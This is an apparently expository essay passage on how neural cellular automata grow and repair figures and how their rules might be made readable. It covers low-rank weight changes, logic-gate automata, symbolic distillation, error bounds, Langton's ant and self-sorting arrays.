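An experimenter can test causation directly in an NCA by saving the state just after a wound, changing one cell, and rerunning the automaton with the same update masks. Any later difference must come from that change. Repeating this at many distances from the wound would show which cells influence the repair, and transfer entropy could help choose which cells to test first.

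The team also examined how a cell's own state and its estimated horizontal and vertical slopes together predict its next update. Some of the information is redundant, meaning that each input provides it alone, and some is synergistic, meaning that it is available only when the inputs are combined. Rule 90 run on a random row is purely synergistic, because knowing one neighbour does not help predict a cell's next state, while knowing both is enough to predict it exactly. In the resting lizard, synergy was the largest part. During recovery, redundancy rose and synergy fell, and the team suggests that overlapping signals protect the repair from local errors. But a wound may simply make all three inputs change together, which would raise redundancy whether or not redundancy helped the repair.

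### Stretching the figure by changing the weights

In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) changed the rule but left the cells and updates alone. They took their question from the biologist D'Arcy Thompson, who showed in 1917 that stretching a grid drawn over one species of fish could produce the outline of another. They asked what change in a shared rule would make the cells grow a stretched figure.

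Their NCA has 32 channels, 96 hidden units and 12,416 parameters. Most random changes to so many numbers would ruin the picture, so the team used low-rank adaptation, a method that developers of large language models use to adjust a trained network cheaply. It leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a change of restricted form:

$$W = W_0 + \beta AB.$$

In the simplest case, rank one, $A$ is a single column of numbers and $B$ a single row, and their product is a full matrix whose rows are all multiples of $B$. In the first layer, $B$ combines the 96 numbers that a cell perceives into one weighted sum, and $A$ adds that sum to the 96 hidden units in fixed proportions. Every cell thus gains one new measurement of its surroundings and one fixed response to it. The second layer receives a change of the same form. The two changes together take 320 numbers, 2.6% of the network, and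 the strength $\beta$ sets how strongly they are applied.

The direct effect is narrow, but at every step of growth it passes through a nonlinear network, to the neighbours and back. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) makes the related point that a low-rank change to a language model's weights may alter its activations in many more directions.

The team trained one such change, or adapter, for width and one for height. The training targets were 25 versions of a single blue fish, covering every combination of widths and heights of 25, 31, 37, 43 and 49 pixels. To stretch the 37-pixel original by a factor $d$, they set $\beta$ in proportion to $\log d$. Doubling $\beta$ therefore squares the stretch factor, so if one value makes the fish 1.2 times as wide, twice that value makes it 1.44 times as wide. Changing the sign of $\beta$ shrinks the fish by the same factor.

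The dial worked for all 25 sizes used in training. The stronger evidence comes from sizes that were not. The team tested widths and heights from 15 to 57 pixels, with 16 runs for each combination, and reports that the adapters generalized well. They judged the results mainly by perceptual similarity, because ordinary pixel error mostly varied with the size of the figure.

Without further training, the two adapters learned from the blue fish also rescaled a differently coloured fish, a green lizard and a red fire extinguisher, and largely preserved their internal features. This was possible because all the figures share a base network, which the team had trained together with 120 adapters, one for each emoji. Each figure's rule consists of this base plus its own adapter. Networks trained from scratch can order their hidden channels differently, so the same change in weights would affect different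 quantities in each. The paper calls the two adapters "universal hyper-directions of scale", but they are universal only among figures built on this base.

Hartl and colleagues can thus predict roughly how wide a figure will grow without simulating its growth or knowing how the cells change its width. Nobody has identified what the added measurement detects, or when during growth it matters. Masumori's team, by contrast, has detailed recordings of a repair but no formula for predicting whether a given wound will heal. The stretching dial shows that researchers can predict one feature of the whole without explaining the mechanism. But the prediction rests on calibration, so it doesn't indicate where the dial will stop working.

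### Directions among 25,000 adapters

The team then froze the base network and trained about 25,000 more adapters, one for each available emoji in each of nine graphic styles. Each adapter has rank 16 and contains 5,120 numbers. They looked for directions in the weights that correspond to visible features, added those directions to other figures' weights, and grew figures from the altered weights.

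| Direction | How the team obtained it | Effect on the grown figure | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and height | The two directions in which the adapters vary most | Compresses or stretches it | Changes its brightness |
| OpenMoji style | Average OpenMoji adapter minus the average of the rest | Adds a blackish outline | Shrinks it |
| Splitting | Average adapter for figures made of two similar parts minus the average of the rest | Splits it in two along the vertical axis | Reversing the change fuses split figures but can lose details |

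The first entry comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. An adapter's position along the first direction correlated at −0.71 with the width of its emoji, and its position along the second correlated at −0.73 with the height. Growing the altered figures shows that these directions control size, which the correlations alone couldn't show.

These two directions are nearly at right angles to the width and height adapters that the team had trained on the blue fish, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Two very different changes to the rule can therefore stretch the same figure, and we can't tell from the visible effect how the cells produce it.

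This kind of control is still limited, and it has side effects. The style direction clearly shrinks the figure even though it hardly overlaps with the two size directions (the cosine is again about 0.1), so comparing the directions in advance would have given little warning. A few leading directions reproduce a figure's rough shape, but accurate copies need thousands. All of the evidence comes from flat emojis, and Hartl's team says that the directions have no clear biophysical meaning yet. The paper also discloses that Astonishing Labs, which co-author Michael Levin co-founded and partly owns, funded some of the research and has certain rights to related inventions.

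None of these automata had been trained on damage, and Hartl and colleagues tried two ways of adding the ability to repair it. They first used the same approach, training a low-rank change, with damage, on top of an automaton that could already grow its figure. This did not make the automaton significantly better at repair.

They then returned to the shared base and trained a new adapter for one figure, this time including damage from the start of training. This one did improve repair. Its weights had a cosine similarity of about 0 with those of the ordinary adapter for the same figure, so the two adapters change the rule in very different ways to grow the same picture. To try to transfer the repair ability, the team subtracted the ordinary adapter from the repairing one and added the difference to another figure's weights, but the result was largely dysfunctional.

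That failure is weak evidence about whether a general repair direction exists. If the two adapters had shared most of their weights, the subtraction would have cancelled whatever was specific to the first figure and left something closer to repair alone. Their cosine was near 0, so almost nothing cancelled. The second figure received the whole repairing adapter for a different picture, minus the weights of an ordinary adapter it had never contained. The first attempt is stronger evidence because it only added to a working automaton. It suggests that repair may require a more extensive change to the rule than a new size does.

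## Writing the rule as a logic circuit or a formula

Hartl and colleagues could stretch a figure by altering an NCA's weights without knowing what the changes made its cells do. The rule consists of thousands of real-valued weights, and it is hard to tell what any one of them contributes. Some researchers have therefore looked for forms of the rule that people can read. They either train a rule built from logic gates, or train an ordinary network and then fit a simpler model to its outputs (distillation).

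*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffLogic CA, a system whose cells store bits instead of real numbers. Its rule is a logic gate network, a kind of network that dates from 2022 and has two-input logic gates as its units.

### How gradient descent chooses a gate

A two-input gate gives 0 or 1 for each of four input pairs, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR, one that always gives 0, one that always gives 1, and two that pass one input through and ignore the other. Training an ordinary neural network changes the strengths of its connections but not the kind of calculation each unit does. In a logic gate network, the wiring between these gates is fixed, and training chooses which of the 16 operations each gate performs.

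Because gradient descent needs smooth changes, the gates work on numbers between 0 and 1 during training, using formulas such as

$$\text{AND}: ab, \qquad \text{OR}: a+b-ab, \qquad \text{XOR}: a+b-2ab, \qquad \text{NOT } a: 1-a.$$

When $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, the formulas give the same answers as the gates. In between, they behave like probabilities. If $a$ and $b$ are the chances that two independent inputs are 1, then $ab$ is the chance that both are. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, AND gives 0.72 and XOR gives 0.26. (The match with probabilities fails when the inputs are not independent. The XOR of a signal with itself is always 0, but the formula gives 0.5 when the signal is 0.5.)

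Each gate also has a learned probability $p_k$ for each of the 16 operations $g_k$, and its output during training is the weighted average

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{16} p_k\, g_k(a,b).$$

Every part of this expression is smooth, so backpropagation can compute how to shift the probabilities. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable operation, a step often called hardening. The hardened circuit can behave differently from the mixture that produced it. For example, a gate that is 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 for the inputs 1 and 0, but outputs 0 once it is hardened into an AND gate. Researchers therefore have to test the hardened circuit itself, even when the training score is good.

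An update has the same two stages as in an ordinary NCA. In the first, perception, several small gate networks called kernels combine each channel's bit in the cell with the corresponding bits in its neighbours. In the second, a larger gate network computes the cell's new state from the kernels' outputs and the cell's own bits. This network outputs the new bits directly, whereas an ordinary NCA adds a change to the old state.

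### The Game of Life in 336 gates

Miotti and colleagues first trained a circuit to compute Life. Each cell had one bit, and the training data were all 512 possible 3×3 blocks, each with the correct next value for the centre cell. The team reports that the circuit learned the rule perfectly. On a larger grid, the hardened circuit produced gliders and the still shapes called blocks, loaves and boats.

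The larger grid adds little evidence, because a circuit that is right for all 512 blocks computes Life correctly for every cell with a full neighbourhood on a grid of any size, and so also reproduces gliders. In the Hacker News thread *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, one reader objected that the training data were equivalent to the rule, so the network had not discovered anything hidden. Another took the experiment as a sanity check, which seems right. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find an exact circuit when every case has a known answer.

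Of the 3,199 gates, 336 were active, meaning they did more than pass one input through. The layer sizes in the paper add up to 2,415 gates, so it is unclear what the 3,199 figure includes. A reader in the thread suspected that Life needs fewer than 350 gates, which is easy to confirm by hand.

The hand-built circuit uses adders. A full adder takes three bits and returns their sum as a two-digit binary number, using five gates. A half adder does the same for two bits with two gates. Three full adders and a half adder, 17 gates in total, turn the eight neighbours into one "ones" bit and four "twos" bits. The number of live neighbours is 2 or 3 if and only if exactly one of the four twos bits is 1, which seven gates can check. The cell is alive at the next step if this check succeeds and either the ones bit or the cell itself is 1. This last step takes two more gates, bringing the total to 26.

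The trained circuit is about 13 times as large. Miotti and colleagues publish a diagram of it, but the evidence that it computes Life comes from the 512 cases, and someone tracing its gates would struggle to find the count of live neighbours. Gates make every step of a rule exact and visible, but a trained circuit may still explain the rule poorly.

### A checkerboard from five gates

For the next experiment, the team specified only the result, a 16×16 checkerboard with squares two cells wide. Each cell had eight bits, one of them visible, and all bits started with random values. The circuit ran for 20 steps, and the loss compared the visible bits with the checkerboard only after the last step.

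The hardened circuit produced the checkerboard with 22 active gates. The team removed the gates that had no path to the output, which left five. Removing a disconnected gate can't change the result, so these five gates produce the same output as the full circuit.

The paper shows the five gates in a diagram but doesn't trace how they make a checkerboard. A rule written by hand, with just three gates, shows how so few can be enough. Give each cell five bits, called $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $v$, and let everything outside the grid count as 0. At each step:

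- the new $a$ is the left neighbour's $b$, and the new $b$ is NOT the left neighbour's $a$
- the new $c$ is the $d$ of the neighbour below, and the new $d$ is NOT that neighbour's $c$
- the new $v$, the visible bit, is the cell's own $b$ XOR its own $d$.

The rule needs only two NOT gates and one XOR gate, connected by wires. Starting from the left edge, the first pair of bits settles into a cycle that repeats every four columns.

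| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bit $b$ forms vertical stripes two cells wide, and by the same reasoning $d$ forms horizontal stripes. The XOR of the two is a checkerboard with 2×2 squares.

This rule reaches the checkerboard from every start. After one step, $a$ and $b$ are correct throughout the first column, whatever they were before, because they depend only on the edge. After two steps they are also correct in the second column, and so on. The same holds for $c$ and $d$, row by row from the bottom. On a 16×16 grid, all four bits are therefore correct after 16 steps, and the visible bit is correct after 17. On a 64×64 grid, the visible bit is correct after 65 steps.

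By the same argument, the pattern will spread from the bottom-left corner toward the top right, form on a grid of any size if the run is long enough, and return after any damage once the damaged cells work again. If only some cells update at each step, the pattern will still form, but later.

Miotti and colleagues learned the corresponding facts about their circuit by running it. They call the spread of the pattern from bottom left to top right "an intriguing emergent property", since nothing in the design favours a direction. When they made the grid four times as large in each dimension and ran the circuit for 80 steps instead of 20, the checkerboard appeared again. When they disabled a large part of the grid, the rest of the pattern held, and it repaired itself after they switched the cells back on.

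The circuit had trained with all cells updating together, but it still produced the checkerboard when they updated only a random 60% of the cells at each step. A second circuit, which trained with random updates from the start, needed up to 50 steps. The team then compared the two circuits on a 64×64 grid while disabling a random 10×10 region at each step, and the second consistently made fewer errors.

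One of the researchers confirmed in the Hacker News thread that the two circuits are different and explained that the second builds the pattern from the top right down. The researcher attributed this direction to an early break in symmetry that probably depends on the random seed. As with the lizards of Sato and colleagues, two successful training runs can produce different rules for the same picture.

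The similarities suggest that the five-gate circuit may also count outward from the edges, but it can't simply be a version of the three-gate rule. Suppose a block of disabled cells covers columns 5 to 14 of a large grid and outputs only zeros. Under the three-gate rule, the block would act as a new left edge for the cells to its right, so column 15 would restart the cycle as if it were column 1. This shift of 14 columns, or three and a half cycles, would invert the checkerboard in those rows all the way to the far side of the grid. Miotti and colleagues, however, report that damage to their circuit's grid stays contained.

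The paper doesn't prove that its circuit reaches the checkerboard from every start, and there seems to be no published proof elsewhere. A 16×16 grid of eight-bit cells has 2^2,048 possible starts, which is far too many to test. But the circuit has only five gates, so a person or a program might find a proof, as researchers have for some hand-designed rules that colour a grid.

### What a complete one-step check costs

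The Life circuit shows the value of testing every neighbourhood, but the number of neighbourhoods doubles with each extra bit a cell can read. A 3×3 block of cells with $n$ bits each contains $9n$ bits, so it has $2^{9n}$ possible states.

| Rule | Bits per cell | Bits in the 3×3 block | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | 1 | 9 | 512 |
| Checkerboard | 8 | 72 | 2^72, about 5 × 10^21 |
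| Coloured grid | 64 | 576 | 2^576, about 10^173 |
| Lizard | 128 | 1,152 | 2^1,152, about 10^347 |

Listing every case for the checkerboard at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years. The pruned circuit makes this unnecessary because its five two-input gates can read at most ten different bits, which leaves at most 2^10 = 1,024 cases to distinguish. Some gates probably take their inputs from other gates, which would lower the number further. A computer can list all of these cases in well under a second.

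This saving comes from the wiring, which shows that the other 62 or more bits in the block have no effect. In a trained NCA, the first layer normally gives every perceived number some weight in every hidden unit, so the wiring doesn't rule out any inputs. Counting gates isn't enough to rule out bits in larger circuits either. The trained lizard's 577 active gates have 1,154 inputs in total, more than the 1,152 bits in the block. Chip designers can often prove facts about circuits of this size with solvers that avoid listing every case, but they must first state the fact they want to prove.

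For the checkerboard, it isn't obvious what that fact should be. The target fixes one bit per cell at step 20 and nothing earlier, so the lines of the rule's table don't each have a right answer, as the lines of Life's table do. A table of 1,024 cases would describe the rule completely without showing that any single line is correct. It would be useful as the starting point for an argument about the whole grid, like the one for the three-gate rule.

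### Larger circuits and the case for them

The coloured grid is a 14×14 pattern of diagonal stripes. Three of each cell's 64 bits set its colour, which allows eight colours. All bits start at 0, so interior cells all begin with the same inputs, and only the edges and corners can give the pattern a direction. The trained circuit reproduced the target pattern after 30 steps with 465 active gates.

The lizard is a 20×20 outline in one colour that grows from a central seed in 12 steps. Its circuit has 577 active gates and grew the same shape on a 40×40 grid, so it does not rely on the grid's edges. A signal travels one cell per step and takes about ten steps to reach the outer cells, which leaves them almost no time to exchange signals. The team reports no damage tests for the lizard, and the loss covered only the final step, so this experiment gives no reason to think the lizard repairs itself.

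Miotti and colleagues report 22, 465 and 577 active gates for the checkerboard, the coloured grid and the lizard, and suggest that circuit size naturally follows the complexity of the pattern. Three patterns are weak evidence for this, especially since the networks also differed in bits per cell and in layers. The number of active gates is also a poor measure of what a pattern requires. Seventeen of the checkerboard's 22 gates had no effect on the output, and the Life circuit used 336 gates for a rule that needs at most 26. Specifying which of the 16 operations a gate performs takes four bits, so listing the operations of the lizard's 577 gates takes 2,308 bits, while the picture itself has only 400 one-bit pixels. The circuit may be readable gate by gate, but it is a longer description of the lizard than a plain copy of the picture.

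Miotti and colleagues argue that rules written as such circuits are readable, learnable, local and discrete, and that chips could run them very quickly without the large matrix multiplications of an ordinary NCA. They hope for "programmable matter", a material whose parts each compute and together carry out any task a designer chooses. Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus built the CAM-8, a machine for running cellular automata, with a similar aim, but struggled to find the local rule for a given task. Miotti's team thinks gradient descent can now find it.

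People who want to understand neural networks also see an advantage in circuits of gates, because a person with enough time could in principle follow everything a circuit does. An explanation of an ordinary network usually accounts for most of its behaviour but leaves an error that could hide further computation. Sceptics answer that a circuit with millions of gates is no more readable than a network with millions of weights, and that people would need a higher-level description of either. The Life circuit partly supports the sceptics, because even 336 gates are enough to obscure a simple count of neighbours. Pruning and simplifying a circuit after training may matter as much as training it in gates.

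Training is also hard to scale. Miotti and colleagues report "significant numerical instabilities" that required a lot of tuning, and they call larger and more complex tasks challenging. They suggest organizing the automaton at several scales and adding gates that learn when to keep or erase a stored bit. Their published circuits are still tiny by the standards of neural networks.

*A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) extends the approach to networks of urban places, which are connected irregularly rather than in a grid. The paper lists three obstacles to using DiffLogic CA there: it mainly targets regular grids, its values must lie between 0 and 1, and logic gates make basic arithmetic hard to express. Adding two eight-bit numbers takes 37 gates with the adders described above, while a single unit in a neural network can add two numbers. The researchers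 therefore modified the gates, aiming to keep them easy to interpret.

### Fitting a formula to a trained network

Formulas suit rules that do arithmetic. In symbolic distillation, researchers run a trained network on many inputs, record its outputs, and search for a short formula that gives nearly the same outputs. The search, called symbolic regression, combines variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. It usually returns several formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and researchers choose among them.

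In *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the method on artificial records of people practising skills, which they generated from known laws. They added random noise to scores on a scale from 0 to 1. With noise below 0.1, the method recovered the laws. At 0.1, it failed on some of the exponential and power laws because the noise made different curves hard to tell apart. At 1, it still identified the main variables but often got the form of the equation wrong.

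Distilling an NCA avoids much of this difficulty, because an experimenter can query the network as often as needed and get exact answers. The number of variables is a more serious obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables and operations allowed. The growing NCA takes in 48 numbers per cell and returns 16, so a direct search would need to find 16 formulas, each with up to 48 variables.

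In *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability*, Alford, Gu and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem by splitting the network into two parts. The network learned from 113,543 simulated systems to predict how long a three-planet system lasts before two of the planets come too close to each other. The first part turns the planets' masses and orbits into a few new variables, and training limited each variable to a combination of only two of the original quantities. The second part predicts the lifetime from the averages and fluctuations of these variables over a short simulation. Symbolic regression then had to replace only the second part, with far fewer inputs than before.

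The resulting formulas were nearly as accurate as the network and did better than symbolic regression without a network. On one set of test systems, they were more accurate than the network, with a typical error of 1.52 powers of ten compared with the network's 1.74. They also generalized to five-planet systems, but with a consistent error when the planets were close together.

Because the formulas were short, Alford and colleagues could trace some mistakes to their source, which is rarely possible with a list of weights. For example, the formulas exaggerated the width of a band of unstable orbits because a single variable was too high in that region.

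*SymTorch* (2026) comes closer to the case of a cell running a shared rule. It provides software for replacing individual components of a network with formulas. One experiment used a graph network, which applies the same learned function to every pair of linked objects. The formula for that function matched the known law of force between the objects. In another experiment, the formulas for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, made better predictions than the network they replaced.

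*Opening the AI black box* (2024) covers recurrent networks, which, like an NCA, apply the same update again and again. The method first tries to translate the hidden state into whole numbers or bits. If that works, it can write the update as a lookup table and search for the simplest formula that fits every row. A program then inserts the formulas into a Python loop. Because the values are discrete, the formulas can reproduce the table exactly. But the method depends on finding a discrete translation, and the hidden channels of a growing NCA hold real numbers that vary smoothly from cell to cell.

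A formula can also contain terms that come from the search rather than the network. *Symbolic Learning to Optimize* (2022) distilled a learned optimizer, a network that repeatedly adjusts the weights of another network, into formulas. Hyperbolic functions kept appearing in them, and the paper suggests that the random search may have favoured these functions because they limit the effect of noisy data. Very short formulas fitted the optimizer poorly, and very long ones tended to overfit, matching chance patterns in the recorded data.

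Nobody seems to have distilled a trained growing NCA into a formula or a circuit. Miotti and colleagues trained their lizard circuit from scratch, so it doesn't explain how any existing NCA grows a lizard. In a sense, a trained NCA already has an exact formula, with 8,192 coefficients. A shorter formula produced by distillation would have to be less accurate.

The two-part approach of Alford and colleagues looks promising. An NCA can mix its hidden channels, so a simple rule for a quantity $a$ may look complicated in a network that stores $2a - b$. A first stage could search for combinations of channels in which the formulas are short. Sato and colleagues estimate that cell states vary in about 3 to 6 dimensions, so a few combinations may be enough. A formula fitted to recordings of undisturbed growth might still fail when the lizard is damaged.

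It would be easier to begin with much smaller rules. The survey *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes μNCA, a family of texture-generating rules that Mordvintsev and Niklasson published in 2021. The smallest has 68 parameters, about 120 times fewer than the growing NCA, so the whole rule would fit in a few lines of print. But a short rule can still be hard to understand. Rule 110 has eight lines, like Rule 90, yet it can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row.

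### Recovering a rule from its runs

The rule of a two-state automaton can often be recovered from a recording alone. Each cell in a recorded step supplies one line of the rule table, which pairs the block before the step with the cell's value after it. On a random 100×100 board of Life, each of the 512 blocks appears about 20 times on average, so a recording of one step is usually enough to fill in the table.

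Neural networks can learn rules from the same kind of data. *Learning Graph Cellular Automata* (2021) traces the idea back to Wulff and Hertz, who trained a small network to imitate one- and two-dimensional automata with complex or chaotic behaviour. According to *Generalization over different cellular automata rules* (2021), William Gilpin showed in 2019 that a network with one 3×3 layer and enough filters, followed by layers that process one cell at a time, can predict any two-state rule on a 3×3 block with 100% accuracy. The network stores the rule as weights, but anyone can convert it into a table by running it on all 512 possible blocks.

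The task is harder if the recordings skip steps, because they don't show which table lines were used in between. *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times* (2020) treats the missing grids as unknowns and searches for a rule and a sequence of grids that fit together. A single large random example can be enough to identify the rule, but several rules may fit if the last grid contains little information. For example, if every cell on a Life board has died, a rule that kills every cell in one step fits the final grid equally well.

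Symbolic regression can recover continuous rules from data in much the same way. One test case in *Learning Interpretable Network Dynamics via Universal Neural Symbolic Regression* (2024) is a simple model of an epidemic, in which the level of infection $X_i$ at place $i$ changes at the rate

$$-X_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,X_j\,(1 - X_i).$$

The first term represents recovery. In the second, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if places $i$ and $j$ are linked, so infection spreads from linked places to the people at $i$ who are not yet infected. Some of the methods in the paper's comparison recovered this expression with the coefficient correct to three decimal places. Others returned quite different formulas, including one with the sine of $X_j$, so a readable formula can be wrong even when the true rule has only two terms.

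### How a small error grows

A distilled formula that is nearly right for one step may be far off after many, because errors from each step carry into the next. To see how far the error can grow, let $F$ be the exact rule for the whole grid and $G$ the simplified one, and start both from the same grid. If the rule uses a random mask, both runs use the same masks. Let $e_t$ be the largest difference between the two runs after $t$ steps, across all cells and channels.

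Two numbers control the growth of $e_t$. The first is $\varepsilon$, the largest error that $G$ makes in one step from a given grid. The second is $L$, the most by which one step of $F$ can stretch a difference between two grids. In each step, the old difference grows by a factor of at most $L$, and the simplified rule adds at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon.$$

The difference starts at zero. It is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon(1 + L)$ after two and $\varepsilon(1 + L + L^2)$ after three. Adding up the series gives

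$$e_t \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $\varepsilon t$ if $L$ is exactly 1.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, which would be invisible on a screen, and the run lasts 64 steps. If $L$ is 0.9, the error stays below 0.01 however long the run lasts. If $L$ is 1, the bound after 64 steps is 0.064. If $L$ is 1.1, the bound is about 4.4, which is useless because colours only range from 0 to 1. How much a given one-step accuracy guarantees over a whole run therefore depends on $L$, a property of the exact rule.

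This bound is hard to apply to the growing NCA. A cell that skips its update keeps its existing error, so with a random mask $L$ can't be less than 1 for a single step. Errors could still shrink over several steps, once every cell has updated. The alive test is a bigger problem. If a cell's alpha is 0.1001 in one run and 0.0999 in the other, and none of its neighbours is above 0.1, the test erases all 16 channels in the second run and none in the first. No finite $L$ covers that case, so the bound holds only as long as the same cells are alive in both runs. Researchers would also need to know $\varepsilon$ for every grid the simplified run reaches, including grids unlike those used to fit the formula.

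However, the bound describes the worst case, and real errors may be much smaller. In one model from *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, a tiny disturbance grew 19-fold, or about 4.7% per step. Using 1.047 as a rough value for $L$ in the formula gives an error of 0.38 after 64 steps, yet that model kept its picture for thousands of steps.

A logic circuit can reproduce Life exactly. If it agrees with Life on all 512 blocks, its error $\varepsilon$ is 0 and it agrees with Life after any number of steps, even though small differences between two Life boards can grow enormously. A circuit that is wrong on just one block would score 99.8%, but the effect of the error would depend on the block. If the block is nine dead cells, every empty region of the board comes alive after one step. An error on a crowded block that seldom occurs may leave a run unaffected for a long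 time before it differs from Life.

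## Experiments on rules whose every line is known

Knowing that a circuit agrees with Life on all 512 possible 3×3 blocks isn't enough to predict what a given Life pattern will do. Some of the best-known surprises in the field come from short rules with no trained weights or hidden channels. Every part of these rules is visible, so the surprises must come from applying them repeatedly.

### A pattern that grows without limit

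Conway conjectured that no Life pattern with finitely many live cells could grow without limit, and offered $50 for a proof or disproof by the end of 1970. He later said he had hoped someone would disprove it. Watching small patterns could not settle the question. The R-pentomino starts with five live cells and changes for 1,103 steps before it stabilizes with 116 live cells. The acorn starts with seven and takes 5,206 steps to stabilize with 633. Someone who watched the acorn for 5,000 steps could easily have concluded that it would never stop.

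Bill Gosper, a mathematician and programmer at MIT, and his colleagues won the prize that November with the glider gun. Its 36 live cells return to the same arrangement every 30 steps, producing one new glider each time. The gliders all leave in the same direction at the same speed, so none catches another or comes back. The number of live cells therefore grows by five every 30 steps, forever. Simulating one cycle proves this, because every later cycle repeats it.

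### Langton's ant

Conway's conjecture covered every finite pattern, so one gun refuted it. Christopher Langton's ant, which dates from 1986, has led to a conjecture that is much harder to settle. The ant stands on a grid of black and white squares and follows two lines:

- On a white square, turn right, make the square black and move forward one square.
- On a black square, turn left, make the square white and move forward one square.

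Langton's ant is a cellular automaton with ten states per cell, since each cell has one of two colours and holds either no ant or an ant facing one of four directions. On an all-white grid, the ant first makes four right turns around a 2×2 block and returns to its starting square. That square is now black, so the ant turns left for the first time.

The ant's track has rotational symmetry for about the first 500 steps, as Etse (2026) describes in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, and then looks erratic until around step 10,000. After that, the ant repeats a cycle of 104 moves, called the highway, that takes it two squares along a diagonal each time. *Ants on the highway* (2024) reports that the erratic phase mostly lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 steps when the grid starts with a single black cell within three cells of the ant.

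The ant never stays within a finite region, whatever the starting colours. *Langton's Ant from the Ant's referential* (2017) calls this the Cohen–Kong theorem. The short proof starts by supposing that the ant does stay in a finite region. The region has finitely many combinations of colours, ant position and direction, so one must recur. From then on the ant repeats a loop and visits each cell of the loop infinitely often.

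The top row of the loop ends on the right in a corner cell. The ant never visits the cell above it or the cell to its right, so it can enter this corner only from the left or from below. Because the ant turns at every step, its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. If the grid is divided like a chessboard, the ant therefore always enters squares of one colour horizontally and squares of the other vertically, so it always enters the corner from the same side.

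If the ant enters from the left, it has to turn right to stay in the loop, because a left turn would take it up. But each visit flips the cell's colour, so on the next visit the ant turns left and leaves the loop. If it enters from below, it has to turn left, and on the next visit it turns right and leaves. Both cases contradict the assumption. A few local facts about the rule therefore guarantee a property of every run, as with the even number of live cells in Rule 90.

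Etse has put limits on how long the ant can stay within a region. No colouring of the region can occur twice during the stay, so the ant can remain in a region of $d$ cells for at most $2^d$ steps. For a square of $n \times n$ cells, he lowers the limit to $(n+1)!$. On an 8×8 board, this is 362,880 steps, compared with about 18 billion billion under the general limit. In a strip two cells high and $n$ cells long, the longest possible stay is exactly $6(n-1)$ steps.

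The highway conjecture, that the ant always ends up on the highway if all but finitely many cells start with the same colour, was still unproved in June 2026. Every simulation so far is consistent with it, according to *Ants on the highway*. A simulation could refute the conjecture by showing an ant that repeats some other cycle for ever, but an ant that stayed erratic for ever would look the same as one that had not reached the highway yet.

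Generalized ants have more colours than Langton's ant and a fixed turn for each. *Sideways on the highways* (2025) shows that a relaxed version of the conjecture fails for such ants. A proof for Langton's ant will therefore have to use something that distinguishes its rule from theirs.

### Arrays that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for surprises in programs that most computer science students learn. A sorting algorithm normally has one controller that puts a list in order. The team instead gave each number in the list its own copy of the algorithm, as a simple model of tissues that arrange themselves along the axis of a body. They used three algorithms:

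- In bubble sort, an element compares itself with its neighbours and swaps with one if the two are out of order.
- In insertion sort, an element swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only once everything to its left is in order.
- In selection sort, an element has a target position, at first the far left. It swaps with the element there if its own value is smaller, and otherwise moves its target one place to the right.

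All three algorithms sorted arrays of 100 elements. Over 100 runs each, bubble sort averaged 2,448.8 swaps, insertion sort 2,482.8 and selection sort 1,095.5. The team then mixed two algorithms at random in one array, and every mixture also sorted completely. The mixture of bubble and insertion sort took 2,476.0 swaps.

The figures for bubble and insertion sort follow from their rules. An inversion is any pair of elements, adjacent or not, in which the larger is to the left of the smaller. Both algorithms swap only neighbours that are out of order, and each swap removes exactly one inversion. The number of swaps therefore equals the number of inversions at the start, regardless of the order in which the elements move. An array of 100 different numbers has 4,950 pairs, and on average half of them are inversions when the order is random, so sorting takes 2,475 swaps on average.

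The same argument guarantees that any mixture of bubble and insertion elements will sort any array, provided that every element keeps getting a turn and no two swaps interfere. In an unsorted array, at least one element is smaller than its left neighbour. Everything before the leftmost such element is in order, so that element can move left under either algorithm. An unsorted array therefore always has a swap available, and the swaps must eventually end because each one removes an inversion. Here, checking two short rules is enough to verify that the collective will sort, even in mixtures that nobody has run.

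### Frozen elements and delayed gratification

To model damaged cells, Zhang and colleagues froze one, two or three elements. An immovable frozen element never changes place, while a movable one never starts a swap but can be swapped by its neighbours. The team counted errors in the final array, meaning elements smaller than their left neighbour, and found fewer when the elements sorted themselves than when a central controller sorted them.

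For bubble sort with immovable elements, you can again work out the errors by hand. Since elements swap only with neighbours, nothing can pass a frozen element, and the parts of the array on either side sort themselves separately. With one frozen element, errors can therefore occur only on its two sides. If $k$ elements lie to its left, the largest of them ends up beside it. This pair is out of order unless the frozen element is the largest of all $k+1$, which has a chance of $1/(k+1)$. The right side works the same way. Averaged over all 100 positions, the expected number of errors is

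$$2 - \frac{2}{100}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1{100}\right) \approx 1.90.$$

The table compares this calculation, extended to two and three randomly placed frozen elements, with the reported averages.

| Immovable elements | Bubble sort, calculated | Bubble sort, reported | Selection sort, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
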